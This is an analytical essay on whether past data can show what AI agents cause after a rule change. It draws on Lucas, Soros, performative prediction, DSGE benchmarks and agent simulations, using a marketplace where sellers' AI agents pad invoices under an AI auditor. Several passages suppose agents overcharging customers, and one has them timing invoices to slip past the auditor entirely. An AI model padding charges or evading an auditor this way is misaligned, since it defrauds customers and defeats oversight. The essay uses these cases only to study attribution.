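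Attribution after the fact is also difficult because an analyst estimating what padding would have been last month without the auditor has to decide which decision rules would have been different. Hammond and colleagues describe two approaches. The simpler one recomputes every agent's decision rule without using last month's behaviour as evidence. The other keeps the decision rules that removing the auditor could not have affected and recomputes the rest. In the marketplace, both give 10%, since each seller has only one best response. In a game with several equilibria, the first approach could credit the auditor with a switch between equilibria that the auditor did not cause.

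### Changes that only some agents can see

The original framework assumed that either every agent knows about a change before choosing a decision rule or none does. Real announcements reach only some agents. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows each agent to see any subset of the changes. In the hiring game, for example, the worker might have another job offer the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota it hasn't disclosed.

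Their method arranges the changes in a sequence so that each agent's view of the game matches the state of the game at some step. The algorithm solves the game at the first step and fixes the decision rules of the agents that will see no later changes. It then applies the next changes, solves the game again for the remaining agents, and repeats this until the sequence ends. The sequence can also undo a change, so the method can represent an agent that acts on false information. The computation is intractable in general, so the method is practical only for fairly small games.

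In the marketplace, this allows for effects between the two. If half of the sellers' agents learn that audits have ended, that half pads by 10% and the other half by 2%, so average padding is 6% and the effect is 4 points.

When agents affect each other, the answer can fall outside the two extremes. Mishra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners, Alice and Bob, can each cooperate with the other or defect. Each serves one year in jail if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Defecting is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both defect and serve four years in total.

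Now suppose an authority changes the rules so that both go free if both cooperate:

| Who knows about the change | What they do | Total years in jail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both defect | 4 |
| Both | Both cooperate, or both defect | 0 or 4 |
| Only Alice | Alice cooperates half the time, Bob defects | 4.5 on average |

The reform does harm when only one prisoner knows about it. If both had known, it could only have helped, and if neither had, it would have done nothing. The result depends on Alice thinking that Bob may cooperate. If she realised that nobody had told him, she would defect too, and the total would be 4. An analyst may therefore need to know both what each agent knows and what it believes the others know.

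### Adaptation as part of being an agent

The argument so far assumes that the sellers' agents would respond to a new audit rate. *Discovering Agents* proposes to define agents by this kind of response, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and goes the wrong way. Trying to go right gives it a 70% chance of reaching the cheese, and trying to go left gives it 30%. If an experimenter swaps the two probabilities for the cheese and the mouse knows, it will go left instead. The mouse is an agent because it adapts in this way. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would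 not change if the pipe were wider.

An experimenter can show that the mouse adapts by moving the cheese in every trial, which gives the mouse a chance to learn. Moving it in a single trial, after the mouse has settled into a habit, does not reveal this. The marketplace's analyst had only the second kind of change, because each day's audit rate was a one-off variation around a stable average. Data like that cannot distinguish an agent that adapts, like the mouse, from one that does not, like the rock.

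By this definition, a system that would never respond to a new regime is not an agent. The argument's main premise therefore seems to hold by definition for any population of AI agents, but the definition doesn't settle whether a particular product is an agent. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a thermostat wired to a heater. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent. Similarly, the paper treats the process of training an AI system by trial and error as an agent, but usually not the trained system once its weights are frozen.

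An agent built on a language model may count as adaptive even with frozen weights, if reading that audits have ended changes how it writes invoices. If it ignores the news, the seller can rewrite its instructions or replace it, so the seller and the software together still adapt. Including the people who control the software as part of the system makes adaptation more certain, but often slower. A thermostat and its designers, for example, adapt only when someone designs a new thermostat, so we can safely treat the thermostat as fixed when making a causal claim about next week.

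The definition also concerns what a system would do if it knew about the change. For their algorithm to identify agents correctly, the researchers assume that every agent knows about each change and responds optimally. Only observation can show whether deployed agents meet either condition.

### The premises

The argument that we cannot learn from past data what an AI system causes under a new regime has six premises. The audit example is set up so that all six are true.

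| Premise | In the audit example | Is it empirical? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' decision rules depend on the regime | Padding depends on the audit rate that sellers expect | Yes for any given product, though true by definition of anything that counts as an agent |
| The change affects something those decision rules depend on | Abolition removes the risk of a fine | Partly: it follows from the agents' goals, but those have to be discovered |
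| The agents find out | The marketplace announces the change | Yes |
| The agents or their operators adapt within the period that the claim covers | They adapt at once | Yes |
| The adaptation is large enough to alter the conclusion | The effect is 8 points instead of 0 | Yes |
| The data cover one regime, and the estimate leaves out how agents choose | Sellers expected a rate of 0.2 throughout | Yes, but anyone can check it from the study |

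If all six premises hold, the conclusion follows without further evidence. Padding depends on the audit rate that sellers expect. That expectation never varied in the data, so the data cannot show how padding would change if it did. Most of the dispute is about the third, fourth and fifth premises. The sixth can also fail. If the marketplace had openly used a different audit rate in the past, an analyst might be able to work out how sellers respond to the rate by comparing the two periods.

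Macroeconomists have thought most about the third premise. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) argues that the critique's relevance depends on whether people perceive a change as a disturbance within a stable regime or as one that alters their decision rules. The daily variation in audits is a disturbance within a stable regime, while openly abolishing audits is a change of regime. Unannounced changes that agents could detect fall between the two. According to *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), earlier work suggests that an estimate based on surprises remains useful when the surprises are small and do not last too long, because the public would take a long time to notice.

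A rough calculation for the marketplace supports this. Suppose sellers learn of every audit, including those that find nothing. If the auditor secretly stops work, a seller will soon become suspicious, because at the old audit rate of 0.2, 20 invoices in a row would go unchecked only about 1% of the time. If the rate instead drops from 0.2 to 0.19, it takes about 6,400 invoices before the gap amounts to two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. The incentive to respond differs even more, since a seller who adjusts its padding gains $32 per invoice after full abolition but only 8 cents after the small cut.

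AI agents may notice small changes sooner than people would if they pool what they observe. If an operator ran agents for 1,000 sellers and the agents shared their records, it would collect 6,400 invoices after fewer than seven from each. *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?* (2021) mentions this possibility for its simulated agents, which learn by trial and error and can use other agents' experience. In its model economy, the agents discover an unannounced change in monetary policy when their old behaviour stops earning high rewards, and then change what they do. The paper also acknowledges that this method is often criticised for slow learning.

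Those agents notice changes partly because they sometimes act at random. Suppose the auditor checked a quarter of all invoices, which was enough to stop sellers from padding, and sellers learned of audits only through fines. If the marketplace then secretly stopped auditing, an agent that never padded would see no change and could keep sending honest invoices indefinitely. An agent that occasionally padded a little would find that it was never fined.

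## Soros's argument that beliefs and events shape each other

A seller's agent that wrongly believes audits are continuing stays honest because of that belief, and so it doesn't see the evidence that would correct it. George Soros has argued since the 1980s that beliefs and events affect each other in this way throughout markets and politics, and that this limits what anyone can predict about them.

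Soros came to the idea as a student at the London School of Economics in the late 1950s. His tutor, the philosopher Karl Popper, held that nobody can know a scientific law with certainty, while the economics Soros was studying assumed perfect knowledge. Soros set out his alternative in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), which academic economists largely ignored until the financial crisis of 2008. He restated it in 2013 in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, an essay for the *Journal of Economic Methodology*.

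### Fallibility and the two functions of thinking

The theory rests on two principles. Fallibility means that participants' views of their situation never match it perfectly. People can know individual facts, but their theories and overall views are biased, inconsistent or both. Reflexivity means that these imperfect views influence the situation through the participants' actions.

According to Soros, thinking has a cognitive function, which is to understand the world, and a manipulative function, which is to change the world in the thinker's interest. Causation runs from the world to the mind in the cognitive function and in the opposite direction in the manipulative function.

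When only the cognitive function is at work, beliefs can be checked against facts that don't depend on them. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes. Soros contrasts this with "I love you", which affects the person who hears it. That person's response may then change the speaker's feelings, and so whether the statement is true. When both functions operate, facts and beliefs depend on each other, so neither function has "a genuinely independent variable".

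One of Soros's financial examples is a company that issues shares while investors overvalue them. Suppose a company has 100 shares and earns $100 a year, or $1 per share. Investors who want a 10% return should pay $10 a share, but they believe the company is growing fast, so they pay $20. The company sells 100 new shares at that price and invests the $2,000 at 10%. It now earns $300 on 200 shares, or $1.50 per share, so investors see the growth they expected. If the new shares had sold for $10, earnings per share would have stayed at $1. An analyst would be wrong to credit the managers with the 50% increase, because all of it came from the investors' mistake.

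Soros thinks every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit and the misconception is that the value of a house doesn't depend on how freely banks lend. Cheap loans raise house prices, fewer borrowers default, and banks relax their standards further. Eventually expectations move so far from reality that people notice, and the process reverses. The reversal is usually faster than the buildup because borrowers have to sell.

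### Where Soros goes beyond Lucas

Lucas also connected beliefs with events, but he thought that once people understand a new rule, their behaviour settles into a new pattern that researchers might be able to work out in advance. Soros expects no new pattern that anyone can rely on. In his account, positive feedback drives participants' views and reality further apart. Negative feedback brings them closer together and may lead to an equilibrium where they match, though he considers such an equilibrium an extreme case.

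Soros also treats the authority as a fallible participant, whereas Lucas's government follows a rule that the analyst can write down and vary. In Soros's account of the euro crisis, the authorities declared government bonds riskless and let banks hold them without setting capital aside. Banks bought the debt of weaker governments for its slightly higher return, and the gap in interest rates almost disappeared. For years this seemed to confirm the official view. Borrowing also fed property and consumption booms in the weaker countries, and investors recognised the risk of default only after Greece revealed a much larger deficit than expected. An analyst modelling this system would have had to include the authorities' mistake.

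Analysts' beliefs can also change the events they describe. A theory about markets can change how people invest, whereas a theory about planets has no effect on their orbits. If a consultancy publishes an accurate estimate of what a purchasing agent saves its users, many firms may believe it and buy the agent. Suppliers' agents would then have more reason to hold out against the purchasing agent, and the estimate would no longer be accurate.

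Soros also argues that researchers can't be sure they have repeated a test. They have to recreate its starting conditions, but nobody can observe beliefs directly, and the same observable conditions can go with different beliefs. The audit data had this problem, since they looked the same whether or not sellers could see the day's audit rate.

### An auditor that reacts to padding

Up to now, the marketplace's auditor has not responded to what sellers do. Recall that a seller's agent pads its invoices by 10 − 40*a* per cent when it expects an audit rate of *a*. Suppose the auditor now announces each evening that tomorrow's rate will be a tenth of today's padding in percentage points, so padding of 2% leads to a rate of 0.2. If padding is *m* today, tomorrow it will be

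max(0, 10 − 4m)

Padding of 2% reproduces itself, because 10 − 4 × 2 = 2. But if padding starts slightly above or below 2%, it never settles:

| Day | Padding if it starts at 2.1% | Padding if it starts at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 |

Whenever padding deviates from 2%, the next deviation is four times as large and in the opposite direction, until padding reaches zero. From then on, the auditor alternates between checking everything and checking nothing. Padding would settle only if the auditor reacted less than a quarter as strongly.

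Anyone who knows both rules and the starting value can calculate the padding on any future day and the auditor's effect on it, even though this looks like the kind of loop Soros describes. Padding would be 10% every day without the auditor and averages 5% in the long run with it, so the auditor removes 5 percentage points on average. A constant checking rate of 0.2 would have removed 8 points with less than half as many checks. Feedback alone therefore does not prevent attribution. Nor does the lack of an independent variable, since the two rules amount to two equations in two unknowns, which mathematicians routinely solve.

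Soros's argument also depends on fallibility, which he agrees comes first. He calls fallibility the main source of Knightian uncertainty, named after Frank Knight, in which people don't know the probabilities of future events or even which events are possible. His claim that there would be no reflexivity without fallibility is harder to accept. In the audit loop, expectations and events still affect each other even though the sellers know tomorrow's rate exactly and the auditor only applies a formula.

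A small amount of fallibility does limited harm. If the analyst knows only that padding started close to 2%, the table shows that they cannot predict whether padding on day 6 will be 10% or zero. They can still say that it will eventually alternate between the two and average 5%, unless it started at exactly 2%. Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, similarly distinguishes forecasting a future state from deriving a testable consequence from a theory. Biologists cannot forecast which species will evolve, but Darwin's theory implied that there should be fossils in pre-Cambrian rocks, and scientists found them a century later. Causal claims can likewise survive when forecasts fail.

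The harm is greater if the analyst's model leaves out something the agents can do. Suppose the sellers' agents notice the pattern, hold back their invoices on days when the auditor checks everything, and send them a day later. The auditor receives no invoices on those days, so it sees no padding and announces an audit rate of zero for the following day. Every invoice then arrives unaudited and padded by 10%. The auditor's effect falls from 5 points to zero, and the analyst would not have found this in a year of data from the old cycle.

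A follower of Lucas would reply that the analyst should have modelled when sellers send invoices as well as how much they pad them, and that would have worked here. Soros's principle implies that the improved model will leave out something else, and Beinhocker gives reasons to think such omissions are common. Analysts and agents have limited data and computing power, and they usually have to work out how the system behaves from inside it. Whether an omission matters depends on the case, so fallibility is a better reason to doubt any particular model than to conclude that no model can work.

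Learning from mistakes doesn't necessarily close the gap. Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on Soros*, point out that a failed prediction counts against a whole set of assumptions without showing which one is false. If padding jumps after an audit reform, for example, the auditor may not know whether sellers disbelieved the announcement, misjudged the fine or found a way round the checks, so it could easily change the wrong part of its model.

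### Predictions that stay true after publication

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern used self-reference to argue against economic forecasting. He reasoned that a forecast with enough authority changes what people do and so invalidates itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a separate paper by Herbert Simon about elections showed that such a forecast can still be correct.

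Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret, from a public one, which can change the outcome. Suppose 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast. For each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, her share falls by half a point, because some supporters decide she doesn't need their votes. Publishing the correct private prediction of 60% would reduce her share to 55%. Publishing a forecast of 56.7% would reduce it to 56.7%, so that forecast would come true.

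*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions. On a square graph, the horizontal axis shows the published forecast and the vertical axis shows the resulting outcome, both from 0% to 100%. If small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, the outcomes form an unbroken line from the left edge to the right. That line must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, at least once.

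The audit loop also has such a point. If the auditor sets its rate at a tenth of a published forecast of tomorrow's padding, the forecast that comes true is 2%. The auditor that goes wrong in the table in effect forecasts that tomorrow's padding will equal today's. A forecaster who knew how sellers respond could publish 2% and be right from the first day.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole model, including how far people will believe the forecast. If half the sellers ignore the forecast of 2% and expect an audit rate of 0.15, that half pads by 4% and average padding is 3%. The forecast that would come true is now 2.33%. A correct public prediction exists in both cases, but a forecaster that misjudges its own credibility won't find it.

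Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging for some situations. When enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy, they can reach a stable outcome by correcting their own errors. If a correct private prediction is possible, then a correct public one is too, even when the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. When everyone copies what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a forecast can come true because everybody believes it.

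The theorem also has limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think social responses do jump, so the theorem rarely applies. For example, suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, and all take it otherwise. A forecast below 50% guarantees a jam and a forecast of 50% or more prevents one, so no forecast is right.

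Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets round the jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. If the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 50%, jams happen half the time and the average forecast is off by only half a point. Perdomo proves that algorithms can find forecasts that are right on average, including within chosen groups of cases, by publishing forecasts and observing what happens, without knowing in advance how people respond. However, the proof assumes that the same forecast in the same circumstances always has the same effect on the odds, and Soros would dispute this. Performative prediction, the machine-learning framework behind this work, dates from 2020 and includes a proof that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

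A forecast can also be accurate without being useful. Suppose a bank is certain to fail if a forecaster predicts failure, certain to survive if the forecaster predicts survival, and equally likely to do either if the forecaster puts the chance of failure at 50%. All three forecasts are correct as probabilities, but the 50% forecast doesn't help identify which banks will fail. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can pass every such test of accuracy and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster who correctly predicts failure in this example has also caused it, so an accurate record doesn't show that a forecaster merely observed events.

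The 1954 papers show that the circularity in Soros's argument doesn't by itself make true predictions impossible, but not that participants will find the prediction that comes true. Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations assumes that they will and, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, built on these proofs. Modigliani and Simon both took a negative view of the theory.

### The 2013 debate

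The *Journal of Economic Methodology* published Soros's essay alongside responses from other scholars. The editors invited 18, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Soros and academics debate reflexivity and economics* (2014). The Institute for New Economic Thinking, which Soros had founded, supported the work of at least two contributors, Beinhocker and Cars Hommes, but the issue also included direct criticism.

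Guala (2013) denied in *Reflexivity and equilibria* that economics needed a new theory. He argued that standard models of rational choice can already describe feedback loops, using multiple equilibria and informational cascades, in which people copy earlier choices instead of relying on their own information. But participants and theorists sometimes lack the information to identify the equilibria and the tipping points between them. Guala's argument is a good reply to Soros's claim about economic theory, but it helps less with attributing an outcome. If a bank could have either survived or collapsed with the same balance sheet, an analyst who cannot tell how close it was to the tipping point cannot say whether one large withdrawal caused the collapse.

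Defenders of Soros saw a wider gap in economics than that. In *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, Davis (2013) argued that standard economics treats knowledge and action as independent when each depends on the other. Beinhocker accepted that rational expectations models include feedback between beliefs and the world, but objected that they leave out the limits on what people can know. In *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, Frydman and Goldberg (2013) wanted to keep mathematical models but make them allow for Knightian uncertainty.

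Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria*, brought experimental evidence. In each market, six people forecast a price for 50 periods, and a computer set the price from the average of their forecasts. The participants didn't know the formula. In some markets a higher average forecast lowered the price, and in others it raised the price:

price = 60 ± (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + a small random shock

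Rational expectations predict a price of 60 in both cases. With the minus sign, prices settled there within about ten periods. With the plus sign, participants agreed on a wrong forecast within two or three periods, and prices kept swinging around 60 without converging.

The formula explains much of the difference. If everyone forecasts 80 in a market with the minus sign, the price comes out near 41 and they learn they were badly wrong. With the plus sign, the price comes out at 79, so their forecasts are 20 away from the rational price but only 1 away from the actual price. Hommes calls this an almost self-fulfilling equilibrium. In a related experiment on an asset with a fundamental value of 60, the price rose past 900, hit the experimenters' ceiling of 1,000, and then crashed.

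These results count against Muth's assumption that individual errors largely cancel out, at least where optimism raises prices. They support Soros's view that participants can hold false beliefs for a long time when those beliefs produce their own evidence. The strength of the response matters as well as its sign. The audit loop also has a minus sign, but it responds about four times as strongly as Hommes's markets and never settles.

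The experiments give less support to the idea that no relationship can be relied on. Hommes reports that a model in which people switch between four simple forecasting rules, favouring those that have recently done well, matched the patterns in both kinds of market. He also argues that such models reduce the force of the Lucas critique, because the simulated people adapt to policy changes. But the close match is for predictions one period ahead that use all the prices so far. Lucas had pointed out that the models he criticised were good at short-term forecasts, so a close match doesn't show that the four rules would still describe behaviour after a change of regime.

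### Whether AI agents are thinking participants

Soros limits reflexivity to situations with "thinking participants". He asks whether a chimpanzee, a dolphin or a computerised stock-trading program would qualify. He leaves the question open, but notes that humans have language, emotions and culture. Agents built on language models have at least language. It is harder to judge whether they have anything like emotions or culture, but his argument about the two functions doesn't use either.

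Beinhocker replaces the requirement that participants think with conditions that are easier to observe. A reflexive system must be complex and contain at least one agent that has a goal, perceives its environment, acts on it, and has an internal model linking what it perceives to what it does. The agent must also revise that model in response to events. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify because its model never changes, but a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets the conditions. Beinhocker thinks the trading robots that hedge funds use have arguably created an artificial reflexive market.

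The sellers' agents pass this test if they keep notes on past audits and use them to change how they write invoices. An agent with frozen weights and no memory is closer to the thermostat, unless the system includes the seller who rewrites its instructions. Beinhocker's requirement is stricter: agents must be able to change the structure of their models as well as the numbers in them. An agent that discovers it can delay its invoices meets this requirement, but one that only adjusts how much it pads them may not.

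Other contributors doubted that reflexivity requires thought. Rosenberg (2013), in *Reflexivity, uncertainty and the unity of science*, started with predators and prey, which evolve in response to each other, and added intentions step by step without changing the nature of the process. Notturno (2013) was sympathetic to Soros in *Soros and Popper*, but also suggested that reflexivity may not be exclusive to social science. Soros conceded in a postscript to his essay that Beinhocker was right that reflexivity should not be reserved for the social sciences.

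Soros's argument therefore seems to apply to AI agents whether or not they think. It requires participants whose expectations guide their actions, whose actions change what they later observe, and whose models contain errors that an analyst cannot fully anticipate. AI agents plausibly meet the first two conditions in any market where they trade repeatedly. The third may hold less strongly for software than for people, because the marketplace could give copies of a seller's agent different announcements and record how much each copy pads its invoices. Nobody can run that test on a human trader. But the test would cover only the agent's current version and wouldn't show how the seller will rewrite the agent's instructions after losing money.

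## The reply that one should estimate what stays fixed

Many economists accepted Lucas's argument and took it as advice about what to estimate. In structural estimation, they use past behaviour to estimate deep parameters, such as preferences and costs, then solve again for the decision rule those parameters imply under the new regime. If this works for AI agents, researchers can still use records from before a rule change to predict its effects.

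### Two regimes in the marketplace

In the marketplace with the AI auditor, the analyst would take the formula for what a seller's agent gains from padding of *m* per cent at an expected audit rate of *a*, and replace the dollar amounts with symbols:

b·m − f·a·m − c·m²/2

where b is the revenue from each point of padding, f is the fine per point on an audited invoice, and c measures how quickly padding drives customers away. The agent does best at

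m = (b − f·a) / c

or at zero if this is negative. The analyst looks for values of b, f and c that reproduce the padding in the records, then puts the new audit rate into the formula.

In the original records, sellers expect a rate of 0.2 and pad by 2%. If the analyst knows that padding brings in $10 a point and that the fine is $40, then c has to be 1, and the formula gives padding of 10% if audits end, which is correct. But this assumes that the agents respond only to the seller's profits. Their developers might have trained them to avoid overcharging, so they act as if each point of padding cost an extra dollar. Then b is 9, and c has to be 0.5 for the formula to still give 2% at a rate of 0.2. With those values, it gives 18% without audits.

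Observing a second regime can distinguish the two versions. Suppose the marketplace once openly ran audits at a rate of 0.1, and sellers padded by 6%. The version with the extra dollar predicts 10% at that rate, so the analyst can reject it. A straight line through the two observations (2% at a rate of 0.2 and 6% at 0.1) has a slope of −40 and reaches 10% at zero, which is the right answer for a marketplace without audits, even though nobody has tried running one.

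The line is enough for that question, and economists have other methods that need no full model. But the line contains no information about the effect of changing the fine, because the fine was $40 throughout. The formula can predict that padding will fall from 6% to 2% if the marketplace doubles the fine to $80 and keeps the audit rate at 0.1. This prediction relies on agents responding to the expected cost of a fine, so that doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the audit rate. Marschak used the same kind of reasoning to make a prediction about an untried commodity tax.

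The analyst also has to know what sellers expected in each regime. If they only half believed the announced rate of 0.1, they would have expected 0.15 and padded by 4%. The line would then have a slope of −20, and the analyst would predict padding of 6% without audits instead of 10%. Leamer (1985) thought it too optimistic to expect to learn from weak economic data both how people form expectations and how the rest of the system works, and called for measuring expectations directly. The marketplace could ask the sellers' agents what audit rate they expect, though an agent's answer may not match the figure that guides its behaviour.

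The method fails if the parameters themselves change. Suppose that after the analyst estimates the line, sellers install new agents that put more weight on revenue and act as if each point of padding brought in $14. When audits end, padding rises to 14%, not the 10% the line predicts. If sellers instead switch agents between the two regimes, the records show the old agents padding by 2% at an audit rate of 0.2 and the new ones padding by 10% at a rate of 0.1. The line through those points predicts 18% padding without audits, which is too high instead of too low.

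Attribution then depends on why the sellers switched. With the new agents and no audits, padding has risen from 2% to 14%. If sellers would have switched anyway, ending the audits caused 8 points of the rise and the new agents caused 4. If they switched because they no longer risked fines, ending the audits caused all 12.

### A test in which the structural model is the truth

Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models apply the structural method to whole economies. They describe households and firms that plan ahead under random shocks, and they assume that tastes and technology don't depend on the government's policy rule. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) used such models to measure how badly purely statistical predictions fail when conditions change.

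Xu's benchmark, DSGE-Gym, has eight simulated economies, ranging from 11 variables to the 230 in a European Central Bank model. Xu generated data from each economy under one policy rule and trained five kinds of statistical model to predict the next period from the current one. They ranged from linear regression to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. All five predicted well in familiar conditions. When Xu made the shocks five times as large, errors rose up to about 40-fold, and the most flexible models did worst.

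Large shocks test how models handle rare events, but Lucas's argument is about changes in policy. To test it, Xu changed the policy rule and compared two groups of models. One was trained only on data from the old regime. The other was trained on the same amount of data, generated by the DSGE model under a range of policy rules and shock sizes. The table gives the transformer's errors after the rule change, in units of each variable's normal variation.

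| Simulated economy | New rule | Error after training on the old regime | Error after training on many regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic business cycle | Government spending rises from about 20% to 25% of output | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Unemployment | Benefits become more generous | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| New firms | Starting a firm becomes 30% cheaper | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Monetary policy | The central bank reacts twice as strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
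| European Central Bank model | The same, for the euro area | 0.16 | 0.25 |

In the first three economies, the new rule moves the economy into states it had not been in before. Cheaper entry, for example, raises the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4 in the model's units. Xu reports that training on model-generated data cuts errors by a factor of 10 to 280 in such cases, though the factor was about 670 for one linear model. In the last two economies, the new rule keeps conditions within their previous range. Models trained on the old regime already did fairly well there, and training on model-generated data helped little or did harm.

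In DSGE-Gym, the same solved structural model produced both the training data and the test data, so these results don't show that structural models predict real economies well. The rules in the test also fell within the range of rules in the wider training set, so the successful models didn't have to extrapolate. Xu acknowledges this and says the most important missing comparison is with varied training data from a source that contains no economic theory. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the theory and how much from the variety.

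The marketplace's analyst could run a similar test by simulating padding from the formula at many audit rates, training a neural network on the results, and checking its predictions against more padding from the same formula. The network would do very well on this test, but if the sellers had meanwhile switched to agents with a gain of $14, its prediction would be wrong by 4 points when audits ended.

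Another of Xu's results suggests that even a nearly correct structural model can do badly. Under large shocks, a simplified solution of the basic economy, accurate only near its normal state, had an error of about 0.80, while a small neural network without any economic theory had an error of about 0.37. The simplified solution used the right theory and parameters, so its error came only from the approximation. Xu also warns that if the real economy differs from the model, the data the model generates can be "confidently wrong".

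Xu also separates what a statistical model can carry over to a new regime from what it can't. This year's investment adds to next year's capital in the same way whatever the central bank does, so a model that has learned this relationship can still use it under a new policy rule. Household spending depends on expectations, so someone has to work it out again for each new rule.

### Letting simulated agents find the new decision rule

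Working out agents' new decision rules is hard when many different agents interact over a long time. One way to compute them is reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. A researcher gives simulated agents an objective, lets them learn under the new policy rule, and records what they do.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) did this for income tax in *The AI Economist*. In their simulated economy, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses over ten tax years. A planner sets the tax rates and learns at the same time as the agents. Before the planner starts optimising, the agents face highly random taxes so they learn to respond to many different rates. The researchers write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt as the taxes change.

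Under the planner's taxes, high-earning agents learned to move income between years so that more of it fell into low-tax brackets. They did not do this under a simplified version of US federal taxes, so data from that regime would not have revealed this adaptation.

Zheng and colleagues also show how a reduced-form estimate can mislead a tax designer. A standard formula for the best tax rates uses the elasticity of income, which is the percentage by which people's income rises when they keep 1% more of each extra dollar. A regression on the simulated taxes and incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87. But when the researchers tried many values in the formula, a value of about 3 produced the taxes with the highest welfare. Much of the gap came from trade between agents. When the highest earner's tax rate went up, that agent bought less wood and stone, so the poorest agents earned less even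 though their own tax rates hadn't changed. The regression doesn't capture this effect because it treats each agent's response as independent.

The planner's taxes also beat the formula's best taxes on one measure of welfare, by 8% in the four-agent economy and 2% in the ten-agent one. In a simpler economy that satisfied the formula's assumptions, the two performed about equally well, which suggests the learning method was sound.

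The claim to escape the critique is still only partly right. The simulation accounts for changing decision rules because its agents relearn under every tax. But what they learn depends on their objective, which Zheng and colleagues chose. That objective penalizes work and gives extra money less value the more an agent already has, at a rate the researchers set. If real taxpayers have different preferences, the simulated agents will learn the wrong decision rule for every tax, however long they train. The researchers accept that their results are not ready for real policy and that future simulations should be calibrated to real data.

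*ADAGE* builds on this work and makes the weaker claim that its approach "helps mitigate" the critique. Its agents' decision rules take the current regime into account, so researchers do not have to retrain them for each new condition, as they did in most earlier simulations. Its outer layer can search for a good tax, but it can also perform the step that Zheng and colleagues left out, adjusting unknown features of the agents until the simulation's output, such as market prices, matches real data. But a match with one regime may not be enough. Two sets of values for b and c reproduced the sellers' 2% padding equally well but gave 10% and 18% when audits ended.

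Simulated agents built on language models don't need a mathematical objective. A researcher can describe the new rule in words and ask what the agent would do. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* claims only that such agents are "less susceptible" to the critique, but it includes an experiment that resembles structural estimation. The researchers told some agents to care only about the total payoff, some only about equality, and some only about themselves. They chose the mix that best matched how people divided money in simple games, then used it to predict people's choices in more complicated two-stage games. Its predictions were far better than those of agents without these instructions. Some stable feature of people's preferences therefore seems to have carried over, though only between closely related games.

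The same paper also shows how a policy change can alter something the researcher never specified. Language models had to hire one of two dishwashers, with or without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The minimum wage raised the average pay of the person hired by $1.31 an hour. When the instructions also gave the typical wage as $12, the effect was $1.98. A likely reason for the difference is that, without this figure, the models infer a typical wage from what the applicants ask for, which the minimum wage raises. So the policy may change the models' expectations as well as their options. According to the paper, researchers generally still need human data to draw firm conclusions from such simulations.

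*LLM Economist* responds to the critique differently, by letting the rules change along with the economy. In one version, simulated workers vote at the end of each tax year on whether to keep the planner. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good planner took office and drifted when a poor one did. In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and left the third about 25% worse off.

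Voting may help a society abandon bad rules, but it doesn't show in advance what an untried rule will do. It could even make attribution harder. The workers took about 120 steps to adjust fully to each tax change, and a tax year lasted 128 steps, so nearly all the data from any one planner's term would come from workers who were still adapting.

### Whether an AI agent has deep parameters

In the audit example, the most important parameters come from outside the agents. Each percentage point of padding on a $1,000 invoice brings in $10, and customers determine how quickly padding drives them away. Any agent that maximises the seller's profit will respond to both, whichever language model it runs on. Switching to a more capable model with the same objective could even make the structural prediction more accurate, since the formula assumes the agent makes the best possible choice.

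Prediction is harder if the agent has learned an objective that differs from the seller's. Brunnermeier's paper for the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), gives the example of a trading system trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns on data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-term bonds gain value when rates fall, so the system may in effect learn the objective of holding long-term bonds. When rates rise, it will still pursue that objective competently and lose money.

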